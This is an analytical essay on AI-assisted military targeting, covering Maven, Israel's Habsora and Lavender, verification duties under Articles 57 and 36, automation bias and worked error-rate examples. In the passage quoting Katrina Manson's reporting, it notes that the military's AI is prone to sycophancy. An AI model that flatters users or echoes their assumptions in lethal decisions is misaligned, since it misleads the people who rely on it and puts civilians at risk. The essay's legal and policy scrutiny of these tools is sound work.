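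An American drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 killed ten civilians, seven of them children. A bombing at the airport three days earlier had killed 13 American service members and at least 170 Afghans, and intelligence warned of another attack. Roque's *USAF inspector general recommends airstrike procedure changes* describes how a strike cell in Qatar wrongly identified Zamarai Ahmadi, an aid worker, as a threat and followed his car. Analysts saw him load a package and judged from its size and his careful handling that it contained explosives, according to documents described in Fox News' *Afghan family continue to mourn lives lost in botched US drone strike*.

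The Air Force Inspector General's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021) attributed the civilian deaths to execution errors "combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns". The inspector general found no violation of the law of war, but recommended procedures to reduce the risk of confirmation bias. The strike cell had watched the car for eight hours without correcting the mistake, because people handle explosives carefully, as they do anything fragile.

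These cases leave plenty of room for a tool to improve on human work, but they don't show that any tool does. Inquiries study strikes that went wrong, so they can't show how often staff identify targets correctly. Crootof quotes experts who examined more than 2,000 incidents and found that misidentification caused half of all civilian harm incidents in Afghanistan. That figure has the same limit, because it is a share of harmful incidents rather than an error rate for identifications.

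Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, cites Pentagon data from one published comparison of human analysts with Maven, the American military's main targeting platform. Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, against 84 per cent for the analysts. In conditions such as bad weather, its accuracy fell below 30 per cent. Bloomberg published these figures in 2024, so they may not reflect how accurate the present version is. They also cover only object recognition, whereas the case for the tools rests largely on their ability to combine records. And analysts who use Maven might do better than either analysts or the software alone.

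Even a gain in accuracy might not reduce the number of mistaken strikes. If staff misidentify 4 per cent of 500 targets, they make 20 mistakes. If a tool halves that rate but lets them process 2,000 targets, they make 40. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that forces use these systems mainly to generate as many potential targets as possible. A defender of these tools could answer that the force would have struck the other 1,500 anyway, only later and with less care. That depends on the war, and on whether the force would have run out of staff or targets first.

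### Checking a target list against other records

Software can search far more records than a person can in the time before a strike. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which an American unit of 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq. They give no error rates for either group, so the comparison is evidence only of capacity and not of accuracy. But a force could use some of the labour it saves to verify targets.

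A program could help verify targets by looking up the coordinates of each entry on a target list in other records, such as public maps, business listings and the no-strike list. If one of them showed a clinic where the target list has a command post, the program would flag the conflict for a person to examine. Some targeting experts hope for a check of this kind against services like Google Maps, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relays reporting by the Los Angeles Times. At least two American intelligence databases have never been connected to the authoritative target database, which dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. Some of the target data for Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old.

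This design avoids much of the confirmation pressure in the courier example because nobody phrases a question. The program runs the same comparison on every entry, looking for a reason to doubt the nomination. By contrast, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes an existing practice in which human reviewers look over a target before a strike and request a computer comparison of satellite images if they notice something odd. As a result, the software does not check targets whose errors nobody suspects.

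In a hypothetical example, a list holds 1,000 buildings, including 20 civilian buildings that staff have listed by mistake. Public maps show a civilian use for 15 of the 20, and also for 50 of the real military objectives, perhaps because a map still shows a closed shop or a base contains a clinic. The program flags these 65 entries. A reviewer who studies the 65 files can find three quarters of the mistakes without rereading the whole list. But fewer than one flag in four points to a mistake, so reviewers may learn to dismiss the flags. The program doesn't flag the other five civilian buildings, and a hurried commander might take the lack of a flag as clearance.

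Checking targets against records works better for buildings than for people. A clinic may appear on a map, but no public record lists who has left an armed group. Several records can also contain the same mistake because it came from a single report.

Much of the benefit requires no AI. At Kunduz the military already had the hospital's coordinates, and CENTCOM's remedy was to load the no-strike list onto aircraft before takeoff. A simple program can compare two sets of coordinates. AI becomes useful when the conflicting evidence is harder to extract, for instance from a new wall in a satellite image or a school's website in Persian. The argument from capacity therefore supports connecting databases at least as strongly as buying a language model.

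Albergotti applies the same reasoning to the February 2026 missile strike on a school in Minab, Iran, calling it an error that AI "would not be likely to make". But officials involved in a Pentagon review later cited overreliance on AI, according to a Bloomberg investigation that Erfan (2026) relays in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*.

The US military has since adopted a version of the idea. The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026), also relaying Bloomberg, reports that Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir, the company behind the platform, made dozens of changes to Maven. It can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is in military or civilian use. This is the best evidence that a force uses automated cross-checking, but the report doesn't say how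 many mistakes it has caught. Maven also cannot correct the authoritative database, so a wrong entry remains there for the next analyst unless a person corrects it.

### The official position that a human decides

American and Israeli commanders defend their AI tools mainly by pointing to the people who use them. DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026) quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, head of Central Command, saying in a March 2026 video, "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot." He added that AI tools can do in seconds work that used to take hours or days. The Morung Express' *US highlights AI use in Iran operations* reported that he repeated at a Pentagon briefing in April that humans are "always in the loop".

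In May, Cooper set out the legal duty in a memo to his forces, telling them to distinguish fighters from civilians in "Every target nomination. Every strike." (Breaking Defense, *In memo to CENTCOM leaders, Cooper warns of duty to protect civilians*, 2026). His spokesman called it a general reminder. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had promised "No stupid rules of engagement" in the war with Iran. Staff who received both messages could reasonably have wondered which one their superiors would reward.

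The IDF (2024), Israel's military, gives more detail in a statement updated in October 2026, which describes two tools. Habsora combines data from separate sources and suggests buildings or other objects for an analyst to look into. Lavender is a database that connects information about members of armed groups. According to the IDF, an analyst must examine a Habsora suggestion independently, and an authorised intelligence officer must then approve the target. A different person, an operational commander, decides whether to strike. The IDF also says that neither tool may be the sole basis for identifying a target, that the same legal definitions and internal rules apply whether or not the tools are used, and that the tools "reduce the risk of errors".

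If staff follow these rules, they have at least two chances to reject a nomination before it reaches the commander. The statement contains no figures on how often they do so or how long an analyst spends on a suggestion. The cross-referencing it describes also differs from the conflict check, because Habsora directs analysts to objects with "greater potential of a military affiliation" and so supplies candidates for attack. The same combined data could show that a candidate is a civilian building, but the IDF does not describe a function that searches for such evidence.

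Verification can be very poor even when a human makes the final decision, since a person can sign every approval supported by a tool that echoes their assumptions. People also made the final decision in the Kunduz and Kabul strikes.

### Crootof's case against the Pentagon

Crootof agrees that the software is the wrong thing to blame, but she has little faith in the official reassurance. She thinks the American military has a "deeply flawed decision-making process" for selecting targets, and that whether the process includes AI is secondary. She writes that having a human in the loop "is not a solution", because people defer to machines and badly designed interfaces mislead them. She also concedes that AI can magnify old errors. She argues that confirmation bias misled the operators in both Afghan strikes, and that adding AI produces such misidentifications "on steroids".

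Crootof complains that the Pentagon knew how to reduce these risks and stopped trying. In August 2022 it published a plan to limit civilian harm, which included instructions for using AI to do so. It then adopted a formal policy, hired about 166 people and set up institutions to carry out the work. Crootof thinks limiting civilian harm also helps the military, since every strike on the wrong target wastes resources. The experts she cites found that special operations missions succeeded more often as their rate of civilian harm fell. She writes that under Hegseth the Pentagon scrapped the policies, eliminated the posts and closed the institutions. Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, dates the end of the programme to 2025. Current and former officials told Allam that the programme would almost certainly have reduced the number of civilians harmed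 over the following year.

Crootof does not expect companies to make up for this. Contractors usually have reasons to talk up their products, and the government shields them from liability for defects. When Anthropic did warn that its model was too unreliable for autonomous weapons, the Pentagon labelled it a supply chain risk. She also sees a gap in the law, because war crimes require wilful conduct and accident victims have no assured route to compensation.

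She therefore wants the Pentagon to overhaul how it selects targets, use AI only where it is appropriate, and design the work around the strengths and weaknesses of both people and machines. She wants it to learn from studies of civilian harm and from high-risk industries that have combined the two. She also calls for holding leaders accountable for reckless choices, and for new legal mechanisms to compensate civilians and increase accountability for accidents, so that the incentive to take care would survive a change of leadership.

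The gap she describes is smaller where a force has neglected its duty to verify, because the state is responsible for that breach even if nobody meant to hit civilians. But she is right that the state's responsibility does not guarantee anything to the people harmed.

Blaming the institution does not settle whether the tool made its failures worse. Kahn and colleagues call automation bias "more accurately a reflection of human error", except where the procedure is for operators to follow the software uncritically. This is hard to dispute as a statement about responsibility, because software cannot be held responsible for a strike. But it would be equally true whether the tool was good or dangerous. To find out which it is, a force needs to know whether the same staff under the same rules would hit more civilians with the tool or without it.

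A tool could plausibly change how an institution fails. A badly chosen cut-off affects every file the software scores, not just those handled by one analyst with a bad habit. Commanders may also treat the tool as a substitute for the people who used to object. Zhang (2026), in *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*, reports that Central Command's civilian harm team shrank from ten people to one. This does not prove that AI caused the cuts, since Allam links the wider dismantling to Hegseth's emphasis on "lethality", which could have led to them without any new software. But a commander can defend such a cut more easily with a tool that is supposed to flag civilian sites.

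The officers who reviewed the loss of Flight 655 considered both human error and design. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff cleared the Aegis system of fault but still recommended redesigning its displays so that the captain could pick out crucial information and perhaps see at a glance whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. The regional commander ordered a correction to a standing directive under which crews labelled every track originating in Iran "unknown assumed enemy".

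## The view that AI tools weaken verification

Critics of decision-support systems object to how people work once software nominates the targets. Reviewers decide faster, on more files, and have fewer reasons to pause over any one of them. A force could then become less likely to notice a wrong target even as it gets better at finding targets. Critics can hold this view and still accept that staff made deadly mistakes without these systems, and even that a particular tool makes fewer.

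### From examining targets to approving them

In *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, Woodcock and Dorsey (2026) describe three changes to the reviewer's work. Software finds, filters and ranks information so quickly that reviewers have less time for each decision. It also produces thousands of suggestions, so the same people have more decisions to make. Finally, in what the two lawyers call "cognitive outsourcing", staff hand over part of their thinking to platforms that combine many models and present the results in ordinary language.

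AI tools make mistakes harder to catch. People tend to defer to a confident answer, a single screen presents the data without showing where each piece came from or how old it is, and nobody has time to look it up elsewhere. Humans remain in the process, but their task becomes "ratifying outputs rather than independently interrogating underlying intelligence".

Woodcock and Dorsey argue that the process loses friction. Suppose an analyst has to telephone another office to ask what a building is used for, then wait a day for a new photograph. The delay gives two people time to question whether the building is still a barracks. Woodcock and Dorsey write that "friction is not inefficiency" because verification, doubt and legal assessment take place during such delays. If the process rarely leaves time for doubt, the presumption of civilian status protects few people.

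Proponents of this view also argue that even if the software makes fewer errors than people do, the error rate of either one alone doesn't settle how they will perform together, because both contribute to the result.

Blanchard and Bruun raise a similar worry but argue for it differently. They argue that the safety of a decision-support system depends on whether users can challenge, correct or disregard its output, and they warn that over-reliance can turn the human into a "passive approver". A tool that ranks targets also influences which ones the user examines, so even a careful reviewer may focus on the targets the software directs her to.

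Some testimony supports this view. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, reviews a book on Maven by the journalist Katrina Manson, in which an officer describes agreeing with the algorithm in rapid succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." According to GZERO Media (2026), he was an artillery targeter who had begun as a sceptic, and he could see little information about why the machine had flagged each target. Manson adds that the US military knows its AI is prone to sycophancy and does not yet have a sufficient fix. But this is one officer's account, and it does not establish how many of the targets he accepted were wrong. If the screen showed a column of tanks, accepting quickly may have been reasonable.

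Dorsey (2026), in *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting?*, traces what she calls "quantification logics" in targeting from the Vietnam War to present-day AI. She argues that over-reliance on computational models risks displacing the contextual judgment that the law requires, and may make civilian harm seem normal. Her subject is the proportionality assessment, but she insists that attackers must exhaust their precautions before and during it. Her argument can be extended to verification. An analyst who sees only a score of "82 per cent" may treat the question as settled, whereas a note that the target may have left the group last year would give the analyst a reason to check again.

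Whitworth (2025), *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*, illustrates the habit. In this speech, the admiral who then headed the US agency responsible for Maven's image analysis says that nothing in targeting is more vital than distinguishing combatants from non-combatants. He then says the best measure of the agency's year is how quickly its models produce results, and reports that their time lag has improved by 80 per cent. Speed was not the agency's only concern, since he also announces that it has accredited two models under a new scheme for checking their reliability.

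### Maven's speed and accuracy

Critics and supporters of the tools often cite the same figures for Maven, which compare 20 people using the system with more than 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq. The figures come from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024), a study based on interviews and observation of an exercise. The 20 people belonged to the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which developed the system through exercises that included filtering for lawful targets and ended with units firing at practice targets.

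Woodcock and Dorsey report an American ambition to generate up to 1,000 targets an hour. Probasco describes the goal as firing units making 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour, including decisions to dismiss targets, and Whitworth used almost the same words in his speech. The difference between targets and decisions matters because a force could dismiss 900 of every 1,000 candidates and still meet the goal Probasco describes. Even so, the pace is alarming, since a cell of 20 people, with one person on each decision, would have 72 seconds per decision.

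Figures from the 2026 war with Iran measure different things. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, writes in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before it existed. GZERO Media reports Manson's figures for Maven's capacity, which rose from about 1,000 to 5,000 targets a day once it included language models. Woodcock and Dorsey cite reports of about 5,000 targets attacked in 96 hours, 2,000 of them generated by xAI's language model Grok. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, give the Pentagon's total of 13,000 strikes in 38 days.

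That total averages about 340 strikes a day, far below the 5,000 targets that Maven could reportedly process. Staff may have rejected many candidates, or the force may have lacked the aircraft or missiles to strike more, or not wanted to. These figures don't include the number of nominations that reviewers rejected, which would be the most direct sign of whether they were examining targets or just approving them.

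The 2024 accuracy figures that Livingstone cites, 60 per cent for Maven and 84 per cent for human analysts, may be narrower than they appear. The Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, describes the 60 per cent as the rate at which Maven's algorithms correctly identified a tank in good weather, falling to 30 per cent in snow. If that is right, the figure mostly measures how often the software recognises a real tank, not how often it labels a tractor as a tank, which is the error the duty to verify is meant to prevent. Kraus gives a more relevant figure from Maven's early deployment in Somalia, when more than half of its detections were incorrect. CSIS writes that the system has improved dramatically since the exercises of 2023 and 2024 but gives no accuracy rate, and no newer one appears to be public.

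The figures are old, but they help explain the critics' concern. An analyst who judges for himself might correctly identify 84 of 100 objects. If he accepts every label the software gives, he will identify only 60, the same as the software, and his skill will make no difference. A better model would raise that number, but his approval would still add nothing.

### The time needed to check an answer

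Checking a tool's output can use up the time the tool saved. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, develop this argument for nuclear early warning, where less than 30 minutes typically pass between a missile's launch and its impact. Supporters hope that AI will detect a launch sooner and give leaders longer to think. But people must still check each alarm, because even a detector with an excellent average record can raise a false one, and the average doesn't show which alarm is false. These checks are slower when the system cannot explain its answer, and they may take as much time as the AI gained, or more.

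How far this applies to ordinary targeting depends on what the tool produces. A reviewer can compare the label "rocket launcher" with the picture in seconds. A summary of a man's links to an armed group is much harder to check, because it may leave out something important. In the example of the phone repairman, the analyst would have found the several hundred innocent calls only by opening the call records, which the summary was meant to make unnecessary.

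CSIS quotes Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, as saying that before these tools, staff spent about 97 per cent of their time getting the data together and 3 per cent analysing it. Suppose, as a rough calculation, that a file once took 100 minutes, 97 for gathering and 3 for judgment. If output per person rises tenfold, each file gets 10 minutes. Keeping the 3 minutes of judgment leaves 7 minutes to check material that people used to spend 97 minutes assembling.

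An anonymous official told Manson that language models had made targeting another five times faster, after an earlier tenfold gain. The combined fiftyfold increase would leave 2 minutes per file, less than the 3 minutes that judgment alone used to take. If judgment still took 3 minutes, the increase could be at most 33-fold, even if software did all the gathering instantly and nobody checked it.

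This only tests whether the claims are consistent with each other. Cukor was speaking loosely, and the tenfold figure counts targets struck by the whole force, not files per analyst. The system also has more users now. Whitworth gave the number of active users as 20,000 in May 2025, and *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports an official's figure of over 100,000 in September 2026. Still, anyone who claims both a fiftyfold gain per person and undiminished human judgment has to explain how people have enough time to exercise that judgment.

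### What Human Rights Watch asked of states

Human Rights Watch makes much the same case as Woodcock and Dorsey in *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for states' informal United Nations discussions of military AI in Geneva in June 2026. It adds that armed forces are adopting AI faster than anyone can test it, and argues that a force that chooses a fast method of attack cannot then use lack of time as an excuse for skipping precautions.

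Its main demand is an immediate moratorium on using any AI system "as the basis for targeting decisions", and immediate transparency about the role of AI in the use of force. The moratorium would last until states met several conditions. Systems that contribute to the use of force would have to be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable, and could not rely on unreliable data or data gathered in violation of human rights. Humans would need meaningful control, and the speed and scale of operations would have to stay within what users can mentally handle. Life-and-death decisions could not become automatic in practice while humans still formally made them.

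Of the conditions, the limit on speed and scale most directly addresses lost friction. It would be hard to apply without a number, such as a maximum of nominations per reviewer per shift, and the briefing doesn't propose one. The word "basis" is also open to dispute. Israel says its tools are never the sole basis for identifying a target, so it could claim to comply already, but a stricter reading would cover any tool that suggests a building to an analyst. The moratorium should probably exclude programs that only search an existing target list for clinics and schools, since they supply reasons against an attack. Human Rights Watch does not make this exception, and banning such programs would remove one of the more promising ways to catch mistakes.

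### Whether the tools cause the loss of friction

The critics' case depends on a causal claim that is hard to establish. Cukor's figures show an opportunity as well as a danger, since a force that only doubled its output would have 50 minutes for each file and could spend 47 of them checking. Blanchard and Bruun themselves note that relieving people of manual review gives them the opportunity for "higher-order thinking". CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions without any loss of rigour, but it infers this from the platform's option for humans to validate the software's labels, which doesn't establish how carefully they do so.

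Even without software, commanders can remove checks that slow targeting. The Decoder reports that American doctrine treats target vetting, which checks the accuracy of the underlying intelligence, as optional. Woodcock and Dorsey accept that AI may not have created the outdated intelligence behind the strike on the school in Minab. On this evidence, one could blame the commanders who set the pace rather than the software.

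Amoroso and colleagues distinguish between inherent and induced scarcity of time. Time is inherently scarce when a missile is in the air. Scarcity is induced when superiors expect people to keep up with the machine, and their example comes from press accounts of Israeli targeting in Gaza. A building that has stood in the same place for 20 years rarely has to be attacked within the hour. When the scarcity is induced, a commander could allow more time, which supports the objection that the tool is not to blame.

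The critics can reply that armed forces buy these tools for speed and are unlikely to use the time saved to check targets more carefully. Probasco reports that the general who championed Maven in the 18th Airborne Corps judged its progress by the efficiency of targeting. Kane and Chaudhry, who favour wider military use of AI, write that the Pentagon requires adoption of leading models within 30 days of their release. In May 2026 it increased the number of AI companies cleared for its most secret networks from one to eight, without a matching increase in staff, legal capacity or facilities for evaluating the models. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, reports that Congress's auditors found the office overseeing responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026. These facts concern oversight of the technology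 rather than the time analysts spend on each file, but they make it less plausible that the Pentagon has been putting the time it saves into checking.

Another reply is that extra time would not restore the exposure to contrary evidence that the tool removed. An analyst who gathers the data himself comes across such evidence even when he isn't looking for it. Amoroso and colleagues point out that a reviewer has the list of proposed targets in front of him but must make an effort to find reasons to reject one, and that people tend to treat what they can see as all there is. Officers also have an incentive to approve targets, because one who wrongly overrides the system will take the blame personally, while one who follows it can blame the system. An officer given 47 spare minutes might well use them to approve more files.

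This second reply is stronger because it identifies an effect the tool has even when commanders do not rush analysts. It is also testable. A force could give two groups of analysts the same number of files and the same time, include some civilians whom staff had wrongly nominated as targets, and let only one group use the tool. If the group with the tool caught fewer of those errors, the tool would be weakening verification by itself. If that group did worse only when its workload rose, the pace would be the cause, and limiting nominations would help more than improving the model. No armed force appears to have published such a trial.

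## The view that the duty to verify covers the design of the tool

An analyst who reviews a nomination depends on the features and the cut-off that other people chose earlier. Wolf argues that the duty to verify also covers those choices. He notes that lawyers writing about precautions with decision-support systems have focused on the operators, especially their time, knowledge and biases. He asks what a force must do about the tool itself.

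### Five stages at which a civilian can become a target

Wolf divides the use of a tool into five stages. In the first, legal qualification, a force decides whom or what it may lawfully attack, for example all active members of an armed group. It then chooses a method for telling members from non-members, such as soldiers at a checkpoint, analysts with files, or software with a human reviewer. Next, it chooses which features will count as signs of membership. In the classification stage, the software and the reviewer apply those features to a particular person. Finally, the force identifies and locates that person to attack him.

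A mistake at any stage can kill civilians even if every other stage goes well. The lawyers may wrongly treat a group's civilian supporters as fighters. The force may use software where its analysts would have made fewer mistakes. The force may choose an identifying feature, such as frequent calls to known members, that a phone repairman also has. The software may malfunction and flag someone who lacks the feature. Or the force may correctly classify a man as a fighter and then follow someone else out of his house.

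Wolf bases his legal argument on the purpose of Article 57. If the article exists to protect civilians from mistaken attacks, the duty to verify must apply wherever a feasible step would make such an attack less likely. He gives the example of a factory that staff correctly assess as a military objective after gathering extra evidence. To protect the pilots, the commander orders them to bomb from a great height, where they cannot tell the factory from similar civilian ones, and they hit the wrong one. If the duty covered only the assessment, it could be lawful to assess a target carefully and then identify it so carelessly that the wrong building is bombed.

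The factory example supports extending the duty forward, from the approval of a target to the attack. Extending it back to the design of a tool is harder to justify, because at that point there may be no attack and no target. An argument from purpose alone would also extend the duty too far. A ministry's recruitment of analysts affects how many civilians it attacks by mistake, but few lawyers would call recruitment target verification. Wolf's view therefore also needs support from the wording of Article 57.

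### Proxy features and a tool that works as designed

Some features are legally determinative, meaning that they are the facts that make someone a lawful target. Suppose a man is a lawful target because he is transporting ammunition for an armed group. A system that could detect people doing this would rely on the same fact that makes him a lawful target. Its mistakes would be detection errors, such as mistaking a crate of fruit for a crate of shells, and a sharper image might prevent them.

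A system that relies on proxy features can detect every feature correctly and still identify a civilian as a target. For example, a man may change his phone often even though he isn't a fighter. A reviewer who checks only whether the data are accurate won't catch this error.

The training data can introduce a misleading proxy that nobody chose. In one of Wolf's examples, most of the targets in the data belong to one ethnic group and most of the civilians to another, so the software learns to treat ethnicity as a sign of being a target. If the force then uses the software where the civilians belong to the first group, it may flag many of them as targets. An operator can try to catch these mistakes one at a time, but only someone who controls the features or the training data can remove their cause.

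### How many of the people flagged are civilians

Wolf's first proposed precaution for proxy features is to establish how often they pick out civilians. Without that figure, a force cannot tell whether the tool separates fighters from civilians well enough to be lawful, or how many lives an improvement would save. The force needs the figure before using the tool, because otherwise it can learn it only from its strikes. Human Rights Watch warns that this is already happening and that "the battlefield has become a testing ground".

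The term "false-positive rate" can refer to two different figures. Wolf defines it as the share of non-targets whom a tool wrongly flags. But when he describes a system with two false positives in every ten, he means the share of flagged people who are not targets.

In an invented example, a region has a million people, of whom 20,000 are fighters. A tool flags 90 per cent of the fighters and 1 per cent of the civilians, which makes 18,000 fighters and 9,800 civilians. Civilians are therefore 35 per cent of the people flagged, although the tool flags only 1 per cent of all civilians. Its maker could truthfully advertise that it classifies 98.8 per cent of the population correctly, but a tool that flagged nobody would classify 98 per cent correctly.

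If most of the fighters leave the group and only 2,000 remain, 85 per cent of the people the same tool flags are civilians. A force therefore cannot assume that a figure from another district or from last year applies.

The force can measure the figure only if it has a sample of people whose status it knows from other evidence. If it relies on the judgments of the same analysts whose past nominations trained the tool, it will count mistakes they share with the tool as correct.

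### What a stricter cut-off changes

The force can flag fewer civilians by raising the cut-off, but it will then miss more fighters. The table continues the example with 20,000 fighters, using invented rates for three other cut-offs.

| Cut-off | Share of fighters and of civilians flagged | Fighters flagged | Civilians flagged | Civilians among those flagged | Fighters missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
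| Loose | 95% and 3% | 19,000 | 29,400 | 61% | 1,000 |
| Original | 90% and 1% | 18,000 | 9,800 | 35% | 2,000 |
| Strict | 80% and 0.4% | 16,000 | 3,920 | 20% | 4,000 |
| Very strict | 60% and 0.1% | 12,000 | 980 | 8% | 8,000 |

Moving from the original cut-off to the strict one takes 5,880 civilians and 2,000 fighters off the list, or almost three civilians for each fighter. Moving from strict to very strict removes another 2,940 civilians and 4,000 fighters, or fewer than one civilian for each fighter. Wolf wants commanders to quantify these effects and weigh them against each other. On these numbers, the case for the first move is much stronger than for the second.

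The share of civilians is also higher near the cut-off than the average for the list. Of the 7,880 people who meet the original cut-off but not the strict one, 75 per cent are civilians, although most people on the whole list are fighters. The presumption of civilian status applies to each person, so a force cannot resolve a doubt about one person by citing the overall accuracy of the list.

States disagree about how certain an attacker must be. According to Sari (2026) in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Norway allows an attack if the person is more likely than not a lawful target, France and Spain require "reasonable certainty", and the United Kingdom gives the benefit of the doubt only when the doubt is "substantial". Without further evidence, attacking people in the band between the two cut-offs would fail even Norway's test. None of these standards gives a programmer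 a number to enter, and Sari and Evans (2026) point out in *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict* that there is no agreement on whether a high level of certainty means a probability of 0.72, 0.81 or 0.98.

Like Schmitt and Schauss, Sari rejects a single threshold. He thinks the certainty required depends on the military advantage and on the risk from misidentifying the target. If he is right, a force would struggle to justify one cut-off for a whole campaign. It might reasonably act on weaker evidence against someone who seems to be preparing a rocket launch than against a suspected courier whom it could investigate for another month.

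### The reviewer and the search for the person

Wolf describes two ways for an operator to catch a tool's mistakes. In the first, which he calls a human plausibility test, the operator looks at the nomination and some of the data behind it and judges whether the nomination seems right. He doubts that anyone could retrace the software's whole calculation in the time available. In the second, the operator checks a feature the tool has not used. Press reports from Gaza describe a check of this kind, in which the operator confirmed only that the person was male.

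A new feature can help a lot if it brings in new information. In the example, a fact that ruled out half of the flagged civilians and none of the fighters would reduce the civilian share from 35 to 21 per cent. But if the tool almost never flags women, checking that each person is male rules out almost nobody.

Under Wolf's test of feasibility, the case for a human check weakens as the tool improves. If one flagged person in a hundred is a civilian, a busy force might argue that checking a hundred files to spare at most one life isn't worth the staff time. The force could use the same argument to skip every check on a list of 10,000 people that included 100 civilians.

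Finding the person adds further errors. A force may search for a man's face or for a substitute such as his phone, which he might lend to his brother. If the force requires a closer match between a camera image and a stored photograph, it picks out fewer of the wrong people but also misses more of the right ones. Suppose the force uses the very strict list, on which 92 per cent are fighters, and its locating software leads to the right person nine times in ten. If everyone it locates by mistake is a civilian, only about 83 strikes in 100 will be aimed at a fighter.

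The Danish and Norwegian military manuals support Wolf's view of this stage. Sari reports that under both manuals, putting someone on an approved list does not fulfil the duty to verify. The Norwegian manual also requires a force that loses sight of a person to identify him again.

### Whether "feasible" means weighing costs and benefits

Wolf's test of humanitarian benefit against military disadvantage is one interpretation of "feasible", which the treaty does not define. Griffiths (2021), in *Feasible precautions during urban attacks*, explains that the negotiators could not agree on a definition. When they ratified the treaty, several states, including Belgium, Canada and the United Kingdom, recorded that they understood the word to mean "practicable or practically possible". Two protocols to a 1980 convention on conventional weapons use the same definition.

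In an example about the choice of weapon, Griffiths, a British army major writing in a personal capacity, reasons much as Wolf does. He says the law may oblige an attacker to use a precision weapon now if that would benefit civilians more than lacking the weapon later would hurt the attacker. On verification, he asks what a reasonable commander would do, and says that a commander who can't use a drone must still consider alternatives such as a ground patrol. Sari describes a duty to systematically use the most effective means reasonably available to obtain the most reliable information possible.

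Weighing therefore has some support, but it is not the settled meaning of "feasible". The choice of meaning could matter if a force owns both a fast version of a tool and a slower one that makes fewer mistakes. On Sari's description, the force would start from the slower version and have to explain why using it was not reasonable. On Wolf's, the force would start with no preference and compare the two.

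Wolf limits his test in two ways. He says only that someone must weigh the benefits against the drawbacks and decide which prevail, and he does not equate this with the proportionality rule for harm to bystanders. He also allows this weighing only if the attack would meet the minimum standards of distinction without the extra precaution. If an extremely high share of the people a tool flags are civilians and the operators don't correct the errors, using it may amount to an indiscriminate attack, which no military advantage can excuse. He doesn't say what share is too high, but a list on which 35 per cent are civilians would be very hard to defend if reviewers corrected none of the errors.

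### Whether Article 57 binds designers and buyers

Article 57 binds those who plan or decide upon an attack. Switzerland, one of the states that wanted to confine the duty to senior commanders, withdrew its reservation in 2005. Sari prefers the British manual's test, which extends responsibility to anyone with discretion over how the attack is carried out, including a single soldier who opens fire on his own initiative. An officer who sets the cut-off during a campaign probably meets that test, because the cut-off determines whose names go forward. The test probably doesn't cover an engineer who chose the features two years earlier with no particular war in mind.

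Sari's analysis of autonomous weapons creates another difficulty for Wolf. Sari argues that the duty to verify attaches to the specific person or object under attack, not to a category. Establishing that rocket launchers are military objectives does not establish that the object on the screen is a launcher rather than a lorry. Likewise, choosing good features for recognising members of a group does not verify that a particular man is a member.

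But Sari also breaks verification into four steps. An attacker must gather information, assess its reliability, apply the legal categories, and confirm that the person or object about to be attacked is the one that staff assessed. The second step makes the tool's design relevant, because a commander who doesn't know whether the tool is wrong about one flagged person in a hundred or one in three cannot assess the reliability of its nominations.

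Sari and Evans reach a similar result by asking what a commander may rely on. A commander can rely on a tool that can meet the legal standard, or have staff review its output. Relying on the tool without enough reassurance would be "no better than flipping a coin". Commanders don't have to test the software personally and may trust the work of developers, testers and trainers, but someone must have done that work.

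The wording of Article 57 fits this narrower account better than Wolf's. On his view, a force already fails to take precautions if it doesn't make a feasible improvement to the features, whereas on the narrower view the breach comes when someone relies on the untested tool in an attack. Once a force starts using the tool, the state has much the same reason to establish the tool's error rate on either view. The difference is greater for individuals, because the narrower view puts the legal burden on a commander who may have had no say in the design.

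### Weapons reviews and the duties of companies

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. This duty applies before the weapon enters service, including in peacetime, so it could cover design choices that Article 57 does not.

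Lawyers disagree about whether Article 36 legal review covers decision-support systems. Sari and Evans argue that a tool whose output only feeds into a commander's decision is neither a means nor a method of warfare, though it could become a method if its nominations led to attacks with no decision in between. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, treats any equipment with a direct impact on a force's offensive capability as a means of warfare. He includes Israel's Lavender and Habsora, even though people make the final decision. Blanchard and Bruun report an ICRC position that a review should cover tools built into weapon platforms and tools that influence how forces use weapons. They add that states have yet to address the question systematically.

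Buchan's reading deals better with confirmation pressure. The exemption that Sari and Evans describe depends on a human decision between the nomination and the attack, and that decision is a weak check if reviewers approve almost everything.

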